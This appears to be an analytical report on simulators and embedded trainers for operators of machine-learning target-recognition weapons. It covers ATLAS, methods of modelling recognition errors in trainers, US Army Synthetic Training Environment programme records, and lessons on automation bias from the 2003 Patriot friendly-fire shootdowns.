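# Simulators and Synthetic Environments for Training Operators of Machine-Learning Weapon Systems

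## Learned weapon systems, their operators and the simulators that train them

A learned weapon system uses a model trained on data, rather than hand-written rules, to detect, classify or rank targets. This target recognition model takes in pictures or signals from a camera, thermal imager or radar and labels the objects in them as targets or non-targets. Its output is often only advice. A machine that marks or recommends targets while a person decides is a targeting aid, and US Army documents usually call the technique "aided target recognition". Operators practise on a trainer, which may be a free-standing simulator or software inside the real vehicle. The person who teaches and runs the session is the instructor.

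The US armed forces are trying such aids for several jobs. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026) describes artillery soldiers using one that draws on many sensors to recommend targets for long-range fire. In spring 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, asked industry for another that would help remote-controlled gun turrets find small drones and tell them from birds. *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (Military Times, 2026) adds that a later phase would put target recognition on soldiers' rifles. Both projects keep a human in the decision, but that protects against a wrong label only if the human can notice one, which takes training.

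### One target, from sensor to trigger

In October 2020, the US Army showed reporters the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), a prototype for tank crews. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), an infrared sensor on the turret rotates continuously to scan the ground, and a machine-learning algorithm picks out possible threats in its images. A small image of each one appears in a column on the left of a touchscreen, while the main part of the screen shows what the gun is pointing at. When the gunner touches a small image, the gun turns to centre the sights on that object, and the fire-control software proposes ammunition and a firing mode. The gunner can accept the proposal and pull the trigger, change the settings, or break off. The whole process can take seconds. The Army claimed in a video that a crew could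 engage three targets in the time it takes to engage one by hand.

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology* (Ratches, 2011) divides the algorithm's work into stages. The software first cleans and stabilizes the image, then finds regions that might contain a target, then classifies what is there in increasing detail: target or clutter, tank or truck, M1A1 or M60. What the gunner sees after an error depends on the stage where it occurred. A detection error can mark a rock as a target or miss a tank, while an identification error gives a real tank the wrong label. If the software can classify a vehicle only as a tank, the crew must determine on its own whether it is friend or foe.

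If the object in the column is a burnt-out truck, the gunner has the larger infrared view and can look for signs that the truck is out of action. The gunner may also have daylight optics, radio reports, a map of friendly positions and a memory of how that stretch of road looked an hour ago. None of these passes through the model, so each is an independent check. The infrared view is a weaker check, because whatever made the truck look operational to the algorithm, such as sun-warmed metal, also appears in the gunner's picture.

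A missed target is harder to catch because no small image appears to prompt the gunner to check. Only a manual search of the ground would find the vehicle, and that is the slow work ATLAS is supposed to take over. C4ISRNET notes that crews would still have to train for manual operation in case the system broke down, and would need their training to verify what the algorithm recommended.

The drone solicitation calls for detection beyond 600 metres, engagement down to 100 metres, and performance against drones flying at 30 metres per second or more. A drone flying straight in at 30 metres per second covers the 500 metres between those ranges in about 17 seconds, and the check and every other step must fit within that time.

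### Written rules and learned recognition

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, and Aegis, the Navy's, also label targets automatically, but by a different method. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares their functions. Each can assign an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile to a radar track, the moving record of one detected object. Each uses inputs such as the track's location, speed and response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In their most automatic modes, both systems fire at threats that meet set parameters unless a person halts the engagement.

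Patriot classifies aircraft using criteria that people wrote down. If it labels a friendly aircraft hostile, an investigator can ask which criterion the aircraft met. A trainer with the same criteria and track data should produce the same wrong label.

Developers train a learned model on labelled examples instead of writing such criteria themselves. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's outputs match the labels. The Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, trains its models on imagery of targets from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged vehicles in poor conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. Developers can only find out whether a model copes with a particular camouflage net by testing it, because no line of its code refers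 to nets.

A recognition model's dependence on its training examples can be as crude as a dependence on viewing angle. BAE Systems has built such a model for the Bradley, an armoured infantry vehicle. Its chief technology officer for intelligence solutions said in Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) that existing training data came from drones looking down on their targets, so developers had to retrain the models for a view along the ground. Models also change fast. The commander of the Army's 4th Infantry Division said in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* that his people had spent the previous week training their models on tanks.

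The difference between rule-based and learned systems matters because much of the combat evidence on operators who followed a machine's mistakes comes from rule-based systems, above all from Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. That evidence probably applies fairly well to operators of learned systems, who also have only a few seconds to judge a label on a screen. It applies less well to building simulators, because a simulator can copy a written rule exactly but cannot as easily reproduce the conditions under which a learned model goes wrong.

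### What a trainer consists of

Armed forces classify simulations by which parts are real. The US Defense Department's glossary, reproduced by Breaking Defense, defines live simulation as real people operating real platforms, for example on training ranges. The exercise African Lion 2026 in Morocco was live in this sense. Staff used an AI platform to speed up a targeting decision, and a person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. An officer told CBS News in *AI warfare is here* (2026) that the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

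Virtual simulation puts real people on simulated equipment. The ATLAS developers had a virtual-reality copy of the display and controller, and most of the 40 soldiers the Army had brought in by October 2020 tried the system that way. They did so more to give feedback on the design than to learn a job. In constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems. Real people can make inputs but do not determine the outcome, according to AcqNotes' *Simulator Types*. An example is the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation, which appears in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Live Virtual Constructive (LVC) Considerations*.

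Live, virtual and constructive training joins all of these in one exercise. The three labels cover only people and equipment, so a trainer counts as virtual whether it contains the weapon's own recognition model or a rough imitation of it, although the difference matters a good deal when training operators of learned weapons.

An old helicopter simulation shows most of the parts that a trainer needs. De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, had Army aviators find vehicles with and without an automatic targeting aid, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulator used a terrain database. The simulated entities placed on it were tanks, personnel carriers, trucks and air-defence vehicles in positions that followed military doctrine, along with rocks, dead trees, wrecks and cows that the aid could mistake for them. One image generator drew the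 scene outside the cockpit. A separate computer did the sensor rendering, which produced the picture from a forward-looking infrared camera. The databases for the two views had to correspond so that each vehicle stood in the same place in both. The weapon software then put detections on a touchscreen for the aviator to accept, reject or relabel.

De Maio and Becker chose stationary targets and high thermal contrast, which gives a clear infrared picture, because they wanted to control the experiment and have both the aviators and the machine perform well. Those conditions were sensible for their purpose but would be a poor choice for a trainer that has to show a model failing, since haze, low contrast and movement are plausible causes of failure.

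A simulator also needs an instructor station and an after-action review to work as a trainer. The instructor uses the station to start the scenario, change the weather, add enemies or simulate equipment failures. After the exercise, the instructor replays the recording and reviews the trainees' decisions with them. The simulator's database holds the true identity of every object, information that may come late or never on a real battlefield. The instructor can therefore show that a vehicle the gunner accepted as a target at a given minute was a wreck, or find a tank that both the gunner and the machine missed.

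The weapon software is the part that is changing most. The US Army now wants trainers inside its vehicles and cockpits, and no longer in what its engineers call separate boxes. Magnuson (2026), in *Army Moving Toward 'Embedded Training' to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises*, reports the chief engineer of the Army's synthetic environment programme as saying that this requires access to digital models of an aircraft's avionics and links to its sensor systems, and that his office is still working out how to do it. (The Synthetic Training Environment, for which the Army builds virtual tanks and terrain, belongs to the same effort.)

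### Three ways to put the model in the trainer

The cheapest method is to script the simulated aid's outputs, deciding in advance what it will get right and wrong. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, did this at the Army Research Laboratory with 24 university students, each of whom acted as a tank gunner while also handling a simulated ground robot and answering questions from a speech synthesiser. Icons on the screen and vibrating pads around the waist indicated the direction of hostile targets. Every student had an aid that was right in 12 cases out of 20. For some, the aid gave ten correct alerts and eight false alarms, missed no targets, and correctly stayed silent twice. For the others, it gave two correct alerts and no false alarms, missed eight targets, and correctly stayed silent ten times.

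Scripting needs no model, and the images only have to look convincing to a person. It also lets an instructor introduce a failure when it will teach the most, a practice called scripted failure injection. However, it assumes that the scriptwriter knows which errors the real model makes and what the scene looks like when it makes them. One script also may not suit every trainee. In Chen and Terrence's data, students who rated their own control of attention as high found more hostile targets with the aid that missed targets, while students who rated it low did better with the aid that gave false alarms. The finding is tentative because the groups were small and none of the students was recruited as a gunner.

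A designer can also let chance decide, drawing errors at random from rates that somebody has measured on the real system. De Maio and Becker's simulation worked in this way, except that the researchers chose the rates. Each object had a probability P of detection on a scan:

P = average + d + r

The average chance of detection was 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how readily the simulated aid reported a target. The term d was +0.02 for tanks, zero for personnel carriers and −0.02 for wheeled vehicles. The term r ranged from +0.08 for the nearest objects to −0.08 for the farthest. Under the stricter setting, a tank at close range had a 0.70 chance of detection and a distant truck 0.50. The same draw, applied to rocks, wrecks and cows, produced the false alarms. Cows got the same +0.02 as tanks. In the worst configuration, 22 such objects produced an average of 19.8 false alarms per scan. The 14 real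 vehicles raised the total to about 32 detections, but the display's ranked list of small images had room for only 18.

This method requires running the real model against real, known targets in enough kinds of terrain and weather to estimate its detection probabilities. Its main assumption is that detections are independent. With an average detection probability of 0.9, independent draws miss all six vehicles of a reconnaissance platoon about once in a million scans (0.1 to the sixth power). If a single cause such as fog or a new camouflage net hides either all six or none, the same average produces a total miss in one scan out of ten. The average number of missed vehicles is identical, but the second pattern is far more dangerous to a crew, and a trainee who practises on independent draws will almost never meet it. If the simulator also draws afresh for every scan, a second scan usually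 finds what the first one missed, whereas a real model scanning the same vehicle from the same spot tends to miss it again.

The remaining option is to install the fielded model in the simulator and run it on rendered sensor imagery, meaning computer-generated pictures or signals meant to match what the real sensor would record. The model's errors then arise from the scene instead of being scripted or randomly generated. BAE Systems does part of this. It uses the VBS4 simulation engine to produce artificial images for training the recognition model that it then installs on the Bradley. An operator trainer would instead run the finished model on rendered scenes while a soldier watched the output.

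Running the weapon's own model in the simulator is the most expensive method. The rendering has to work for the model as well as for a person, which may require details whose absence no person would notice. The training organisation also needs a copy of the model, the rights and security clearance to use it, hardware fast enough to run it, and a new copy after every retraining. The method depends on failure agreement, used here to mean the extent to which a model fails on the same cases in simulation as in reality. Equal average accuracy does not establish failure agreement, because a model could be right nine times out of ten in both settings but fail on mud and smoke in reality and on an odd texture on a rendered hillside in simulation. If the developer trained the model on images from the same engine that drives the simulator, the model may well perform better there than it ever will outdoors.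 These are all forms of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and behaviour in the world.

### What practice can teach, rightly or wrongly

Transfer of training is the effect that simulator practice has on performance with the real system. In *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, Ranaudo (2018) describes transfer in pilots as positive when a habit from one setting helps with an activity in another, and negative when the habit interferes.

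Negative training is practice that teaches a response which is wrong on the real system. The *Manual on Aeroplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2014), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, stresses that the error is unintentional and that the training may reduce the safety it was meant to increase. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns airlines that they risk negative transfer if they teach manoeuvres for which nobody has evaluated their simulators. An example with a learned weapon system would be a gunner who learns, from a simulator that draws its results at random, that a second scan corrects a miss.

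Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because no alert came. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey report that it occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Researchers distinguish the two terms differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute failures after wrong advice to automation bias and failures after missing advice to complacency, so an omission error in Kahn's scheme can be complacency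 in theirs.

A trainer should produce calibrated reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Operators cannot learn this from a single reliability figure, as Chen and Terrence's two aids show. Both were 60 per cent reliable, but they made different errors. Eight of the first aid's 18 alerts were false, but its silence was always correct. The second aid's alerts were all correct, but its silence was wrong 8 times out of 18. A gunner should therefore check the first aid's alerts and trust its silence, and do the reverse with the second. A gunner who trained on one aid and used the other in combat would have learned the wrong habit.

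### The question and the evidence

The central question is whether a simulator can reproduce the conditions that make a real model fail, or whether it gives operators unfounded confidence. No single kind of evidence answers it. Tests of recognition models on rendered imagery bear directly on failure agreement but involve no trainees, while experiments like Chen and Terrence's study people without using a real model. Programme records show what armies have bought and what they require of it. Investigations of friendly-fire shootdowns and aircraft accidents trace what crews did when the real system behaved in ways their training had not covered. Exercises add an opponent who wants the machine to make mistakes. Aviation authorities' rules for approving flight simulators set out how much checking against real data a regulator demands before simulator practice may count as training.

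## What the US Army's training programmes have built, from official records

The Synthetic Training Environment (STE) is the US Army's programme to replace many separate simulators with connected ones that share terrain, data and software. If large numbers of soldiers practise with learned weapon systems, they will probably use STE equipment or vehicles linked to it. The programme was a new start in fiscal 2018, according to that year's edition of *Synthetic Training Environment Refine & Prototype*, an Army budget exhibit that justifies a request to Congress. The Army wanted a system for training whole units together, with one set of terrain and common models delivered over its network.

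The first budgets were erratic. The Army requested $1.6 million for fiscal 2018 and planned about $109 million over five years, but its fiscal 2020 budget exhibit shows $109.2 million for 2018 alone. For 2019 it requested $77.9 million, according to its exhibit for that year, and received $39.9 million. *Synthetic Training Environment Refinement & Prototyping*, on HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks federal spending, gives figures for later years.

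| Fiscal year | Research funding, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 109.2 |
| 2019 | 39.9 |
| 2020 | 99.4 |
| 2021 | 112.1 |
| 2022 | 198.8 |
| 2023 | 236.4 |
| 2024 | 115.5 |
| 2025 (enacted) | 115.1 |
| 2026 (requested) | 240.9 |

The figures up to 2025 total about $1.03 billion. This covers development and prototypes, while the Army pays for production equipment from other accounts.

### The components

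One World Terrain is the STE's three-dimensional map of the Earth. Its software converts raw terrain data into a standard format that the other simulators can load, according to a 2025 industry briefing by PEO STRI, the office that bought the Army's simulators at the time. Keeping the map current is laborious because, according to an NTSA slide, its models are static while the world changes.

The training simulation software runs the virtual world and drives the simulator hardware. The training management tool lets staff build and run scenarios and assess the results, and it provides constructive simulation for battalions and smaller units. An instructor who wanted a simulated targeting aid to show a wrong label would presumably have to use these two programs.

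The Reconfigurable Virtual Collective Trainer (RVCT) is the hardware, with versions for aircraft and ground vehicles. According to HigherGov, a set includes instructor stations, vehicle and cockpit kits, drone control stations and laptops for soldiers on foot. PEO STRI describes the design as the minimum hardware needed to represent a platform's form, fit and function. The Army wants to accredit the RVCT so it can retire two older simulator families, one for aircrews and one for armoured crews.

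The live training systems simulate the effects of weapons in field exercises. The first increment consists of training versions of hand grenades, Claymore mines, two sizes of mortar and the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. A second increment is meant to replace the laser equipment that soldiers now use to simulate shooting one another.

Next Generation Constructive simulates large formations for commanders and staffs at brigade level and above. PEO STRI planned to have it ready for a corps-level exercise in the last quarter of 2026, and the Army suspended fiscal 2026 development money for the older simulation to speed up the STE, according to HigherGov. A staff officer could use this kind of simulation to practise with an AI tool that ranks targets for artillery. A tank gunner would need the RVCT and its software, which the Army has had the most trouble with.

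### Restarting the software

In June 2019 the Army gave VT MAK a $95 million agreement for the simulation software and management tool. The company had passed a technical assessment by January 2020 (Gill, 2020, *VT MAK completes Synthetic Training Environment technical assessment*). By 2025, however, PEO STRI named a different firm, Cole Engineering Services, as the current contractor. PEO STRI planned to invite new bids early that year and to award agreements worth more than $350 million by September 2026.

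The invitation was delayed, and on 11 June 2026 the Army instead issued a request for information, which asks companies what they could offer without committing the Army to buy anything. The U.S. Army's *Synthetic Training Environment (STE) Virtual Collective Training Software (VCTS) Solution* (2026) renamed the effort, which had been called "Training Simulation Software and Training Management Tool". In the notice, the Army describes its virtual training modernisation as "at a critical juncture" and calls for mature, stable software. Past work, it says, had shown a need for better stability, more simulated objects, and faster integration of drones and new platforms. The Army also asked companies which of its requirements caused instability or raised costs without a measurable training benefit. It had already installed RVCT hardware at 13 sites.

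The U.S. Army issued a draft call for bids, *Synthetic Training Environment (STE) Virtual Software (VSW)* (2026), on 27 August. It divides the work into five lots that include core software, simulation applications and connections to hardware, worth about $250 million in total. It lists the same contracting officials as the June notice and appears to continue that effort under a third name.

In *CPE ST3 Redefining Risk and Innovation Through Its People* (Marino, 2026), Army technology chief Marwane Bahbaz recalls a project to modernise virtual training whose first version did not work after about a year. The Army reset the project but kept what he calls the same mindset, and overly rigid requirements caused further delays. Bahbaz does not name the project; his description fits the STE software but could also fit another effort.

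A program that struggles to keep a simulated battle stable is poorly suited to hosting a learned targeting system whose recognition model needs detailed sensor imagery many times a second. The Army may also be reluctant to add such a demanding requirement when it is looking for requirements to drop.

### A year of reorganisation

On 6 February 2026, PEO STRI became the Capability Program Executive Simulation, Training, Test and Threat, or CPE ST3 (*Program Executive Officer Simulation, Training and Instrumentation (PEO STRI) Redesignated*, CPE ST3, 2026). It now belongs to the Army's portfolio for command and control. CPE ST3's head, Brigadier General Christine Beeler, said that training and command systems use the same underlying technology (*Army Rebrands its Training, Simulation Acquisition Office*, Magnuson, 2026).

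On 12 March the organisation merged two project offices, one for synthetic environments and one for cyber, test and training, into Project Manager Simulation, according to CPE ST3 (2026). In August another office, which handles virtual training systems and dates from 1978, moved to a different portfolio headquartered near Detroit. Halldale's *US Army Realigns Virtual Training Office Under Reform* (2026) describes the move as part of the same acquisition reform.

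The new arrangement may make it easier to connect trainers to AI tools in command posts. The 4th Infantry Division's tank-recognition experiments, for instance, were part of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control project. The arrangement is less likely to help with a targeting aid in a tank's sights, because ground vehicles have their own portfolio, and someone has to arrange for the office that buys the weapon to share the model with the office that buys the trainer.

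The engineers trying to build training devices into real vehicles and cockpits, an approach called embedded training, have the same problem. Their chief engineer, Amit Kapadia, said in April that embedded training required coordination with the managers of other portfolios, Magnuson reported. Kapadia gave the Army's future assault helicopter as an example and said his organisation was creating a post of chief engineer for embedded training.

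By September the Army had a contract for a first installation. Halldale's *Army Combat Vehicles Get First Embedded Trainer* (2026) reports that BAE Systems OneArc will fit its system to a platoon of combat vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas, where crews will practise precision gunnery using the vehicles' own controls. The company calls it the first commercially available embedded trainer in a US Army combat vehicle. BAE also developed the recognition model for the Bradley, so it has experience with both embedded training and target recognition, but its announcement covers gunnery and does not mention target recognition.

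Trainees in a real vehicle work with the real model only if the simulator feeds its artificial picture into the system ahead of the recognition software, as if the picture had come from the sensor. If the simulator draws targets and boxes straight onto the gunner's screen, the model never runs and the crew sees scripted advice.

### The 90-day rework of the Apache trainer

The aircraft version of the RVCT needed enough repair that the Army's aviation school and training command turned to a government laboratory. *Lab integrates collective trainer architecture in rapid prototype success* (Skelley, 2026) describes how the laboratory took 90 days to redesign the simulation host, the part that runs the simulated aircraft, for the AH-64E Apache attack helicopter, using commercial products that the school already used. Senior pilots of the Apache and the Chinook transport helicopter tried the result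 on 14 July. One called it "40,000 times better", and the pilots reported little eyestrain from the mixed-reality headsets.

Skelley attributes the work to "outstanding concerns" about the programme but does not list them. The laboratory's planned additions give some idea of these concerns and include realistic radio communications in place of permanently open microphones, better weapons and sensors, ground units, drones, and improved rendering between the sensor picture and the view out of the window.

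The last of these, the match between the sensor picture and the outside view, matters most for learned targeting. A pilot who doubts a label can compare the two views, but the comparison is informative only if they agree when nothing is wrong. De Maio and Becker's simulator had to match them in 1994. If poor rendering makes them differ in a trainer, pilots may learn to ignore a mismatch that would be a valuable warning in flight.

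Skelley also warns that a simulator with inaccurate threats, wingmen or communications will give pilots habits unsuited to combat, a problem known as negative training. There is little evidence that the rework avoids this. The laboratory reports that a few experienced pilots liked the reworked device, but their comments concern how it felt to fly. Nobody reported testing whether crews who practised on it fought better afterwards.

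### What auditors and testers have checked

Programme records are good evidence of what the Army intended, when it expected delivery and how much it spent, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone learned anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found a similar weakness in the Army's own analysis before the STE began. GAO's *Army Training* (2016) examined virtual training devices at a time when the Army's training priorities included realistic battlefield conditions. It found gaps in how the Army analysed the devices' effectiveness and linked them to its training strategies, according to ExecutiveGov.

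One device cost $12 million and would appear in a purchase record as a delivered capability. Soldiers used it for 435 of the 33,222 hours it was available in fiscal 2015, or about 1.3 per cent, FedScoop reported. Officials told the auditors that soldiers who had tried it found live training more effective, and that one site lacked qualified instructors to run it.

In February 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) observed a demonstration of the STE's first live training devices at an Army training centre in Louisiana. Its report, *Synthetic Training Environment Live Training Systems (STE-LTS)*, concludes that the devices could improve training by adding weapons that soldiers previously could not simulate, but that each type had its own reliability and network failures, which together made the exercise less realistic. The office recommended that the Army fix these failures before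 production and reduce the differences between the devices and the real weapons.

The test office said that simulated effects must be accurate so that soldiers form an appropriate sense of how effective a weapon is in their own hands and how dangerous it is in an enemy's. That reasoning applies well beyond grenades. For a targeting aid, a test could check whether a gunner's sense of how often the machine is right matches its real record after a week in the simulator. The test office did not examine this, since none of the five devices recognises targets.

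DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report does not list the RVCT, where a gunner might encounter such an aid, among Army programmes. The Army has run its own trial of the STE with soldiers, including Apache crews, to assess whether the system was effective, suitable and survivable for training. That assessment could include whether soldiers learned from the system, but it did not have to. Novogradac, writing for the US Army Operational Test Command, says the trial data go to an evaluation centre, which writes a report for senior leaders.

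### Learned targeting in the stated requirements

None of these public records includes a requirement that a trainer contain a weapon's fielded recognition model, reproduce the model's error rates, or let an instructor stage the model's failures. The June request for information gives the most detail on the virtual software. Its questions to companies cover product maturity, architecture, scale, terrain, data, cybersecurity, licensing and future plans. The software must integrate drones, but the request does not mention the models that might identify them.

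The Army plans to use artificial intelligence mostly to help run the training. PEO STRI's technical priorities for the STE list it under decision making, behaviour and after-action review. A model that steers simulated enemies or summarises an exercise can be useful without teaching trainees to doubt a targeting aid. PEO STRI comes closer to that kind of training when it proposes building the STE software and Next Generation Constructive alongside the new command and control system, to take advantage of AI decision tools that staffs already use. This could bring a real targeting model into an exercise, but it would not oblige anyone to show trainees the model's mistakes.

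The test office lists "guided and autonomous weapons" among 12 types of engagement that live training should eventually cover, but its concern there is with simulating the weapons' effects. PEO STRI includes "platform concurrency", meaning that the trainer is updated to match changes to the vehicle, in the work planned under the next RVCT contract. Depending on how a contract defines the platform, this could include the vehicle's recognition model or only its controls and displays.

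A modernisation effort can easily leave out a learned model, as one prize competition shows. CPE ST3 (2026) is offering $450,000 for, among other things, software that turns engineering data into simulation content. Contestants must convert design drawings and formal system descriptions, then demonstrate drones as weapons, as defences and as threats. Drawings can give a simulator the drone's shape and connections, but they don't show what errors a recognition model will make.

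The lack of a published requirement does not prove that none exists. Detailed requirements are normally in contract documents, such as the draft statement of work that the U.S. Army (2025) attached to its RVCT notice for industry. A weapon's error rates are probably secret, since an enemy could use them to learn how to hide from it. The office that buys a targeting aid may also be buying a separate trainer for it. Outside readers have no public requirement against which to check the STE on this point, so they cannot tell whether the Army has met one.

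### Britain and China

The available accounts from two other forces are less detailed and more promotional. In Britain, more than 300 soldiers of 16 Air Assault Brigade took part in Pegasus Athena, a three-day exercise that combined live, virtual and constructive training. Halldale's *British Army Tests Integrated Live Virtual Training* (2026) relies largely on the supplier, Elbit Systems UK. In the sequence it describes, soldiers searched for and found targets themselves in one simulator and called for artillery fire through another, and the effects appeared in all the simulators. Elbit collected performance data, but the account includes no results.

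A Chinese official newspaper describes an exercise closer to a staged failure. For *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) watched a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, train on a simulator it had upgraded with AI. An unidentified aircraft approached at an altitude of 1,000 metres. The commander identified it, judged the threat high and ordered jamming. The exercise controllers then announced that the target could resist jamming, and the crew had to deal with a drone closing from five kilometres to one.

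The controllers made a countermeasure fail but did not change the identification. Trainees therefore learn to have a second weapon ready but have no reason to question the first label. The scoring could even discourage them from checking it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system analyses training data to show which teams reacted slowly or coordinated badly, and a team that stopped to check a label would presumably look slow.

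## What investigations of friendly-fire shootdowns found about training

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot units trained to react fast, which makes sense when a missile may arrive within seconds. Early in the war, they shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot classifies targets by written rules rather than machine learning, but its crews, like operators of a machine-learning weapon system, had very little time to decide whether a classification was wrong.

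*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the main combat phase. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. The friendly-fire shares of these engagements, 18 and 25 per cent, do not measure the chance that a crew would fire at a friendly aircraft, because they exclude the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

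### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a US Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the Tornado's flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, as the aircraft began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The criteria were broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the RAF board thought they should have fitted the known Iraqi threat much more closely.

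Patriot sent an IFF challenge, but the Tornado did not answer. Its encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider air picture. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

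The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board put the time available at about a minute, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters for training because a minute is long enough to radio the neighbouring battery, whereas in ten seconds a crew can do little beyond what it has practised.

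The board listed firing doctrine and training together as one of eight contributory factors. It considered the crew fully trained, but found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected the specific Iraqi threat and the recognition of false alarms. A training simulator running Patriot's own rules could have reproduced this false alarm with little more than the simulated track of a descending aircraft whose IFF did not respond.

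### An F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries provided one by putting their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The computer could still select a target, but nothing would fire until a launcher returned to ready.

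Just over a week after the first shootdown, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

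Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He also believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The crews needed practice with the combination of automatic mode and standby launchers. Commanders had improvised it during the war, so peacetime training is unlikely to have covered it. Practice in questioning aircraft labels would not have helped much, since the screen showed a ballistic missile and no one had chosen the F/A-18 as a target.

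The false track would also have been harder to simulate than the Tornado's wrong label. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce trajectories for missiles that did not exist. A simulator that represents a single battery would not produce such a track unless someone had already discovered the interference and programmed it in.

The Army later added a Weapon Safe control to Patriot, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It has the same effect as standby without the hidden risk. Hawley reports in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that such design changes altered how crews used the system and so created new training needs. Design and training were more closely connected than he had expected.

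### How a known fault stayed out of training

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory why such an accident had become almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of what each operator had done. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss in Texas and watched Patriot crews train.

The team traced the problem to Patriot's design. Engineers had automated many functions and left the crew to handle whatever tasks the machine could not, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the system could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and information about the fault did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for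 the errors but never tested the assumption.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had strengthened the belief that the system was right. Units taught their crews to react quickly, engage early and trust it without question. Crews practised air battles by repeating fixed routines, much as they practised setting up the equipment. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called for more high-level judgement. Evaluators tested only the drills, so crews who were good at them, and their commanders, believed the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

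Hawley describes the result as automation bias, but he warns against putting much of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. His explanation is plausible, and the test results support the part about the known fault. But the study did not compare crews trained in different ways, so it cannot show that better-trained crews would have held their fire.

Short training was another suspected cause. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, estimated that a new US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, and an enlisted operator after about nine. More than half of the enlisted operators' initial course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for the equivalent post, and a US civilian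 air traffic controller on long-distance routes needed 28 to 40 months. The researchers did not claim that the Israelis had found the right length, and they gave no error rates for Israeli crews, so the comparison does not show how many errors longer training would prevent.

### The call for "unbriefed surprises"

In 2004, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but Hawley's team published extracts. The board wanted operators to have more control over engagements. It also wanted better simulations, so that crews could practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". A simulator for a machine-learning weapon system might create such a surprise by injecting a scripted failure without warning the trainee.

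Hawley and colleagues supported the recommendation but thought it would be easy to carry out badly. If a school simply added the 2003 shootdowns to its scenarios, crews would learn those two abnormal cases as routine drills, but the next war would bring different anomalies. Trainees also recognise a scenario after about three uses with the same group and start playing to beat it.

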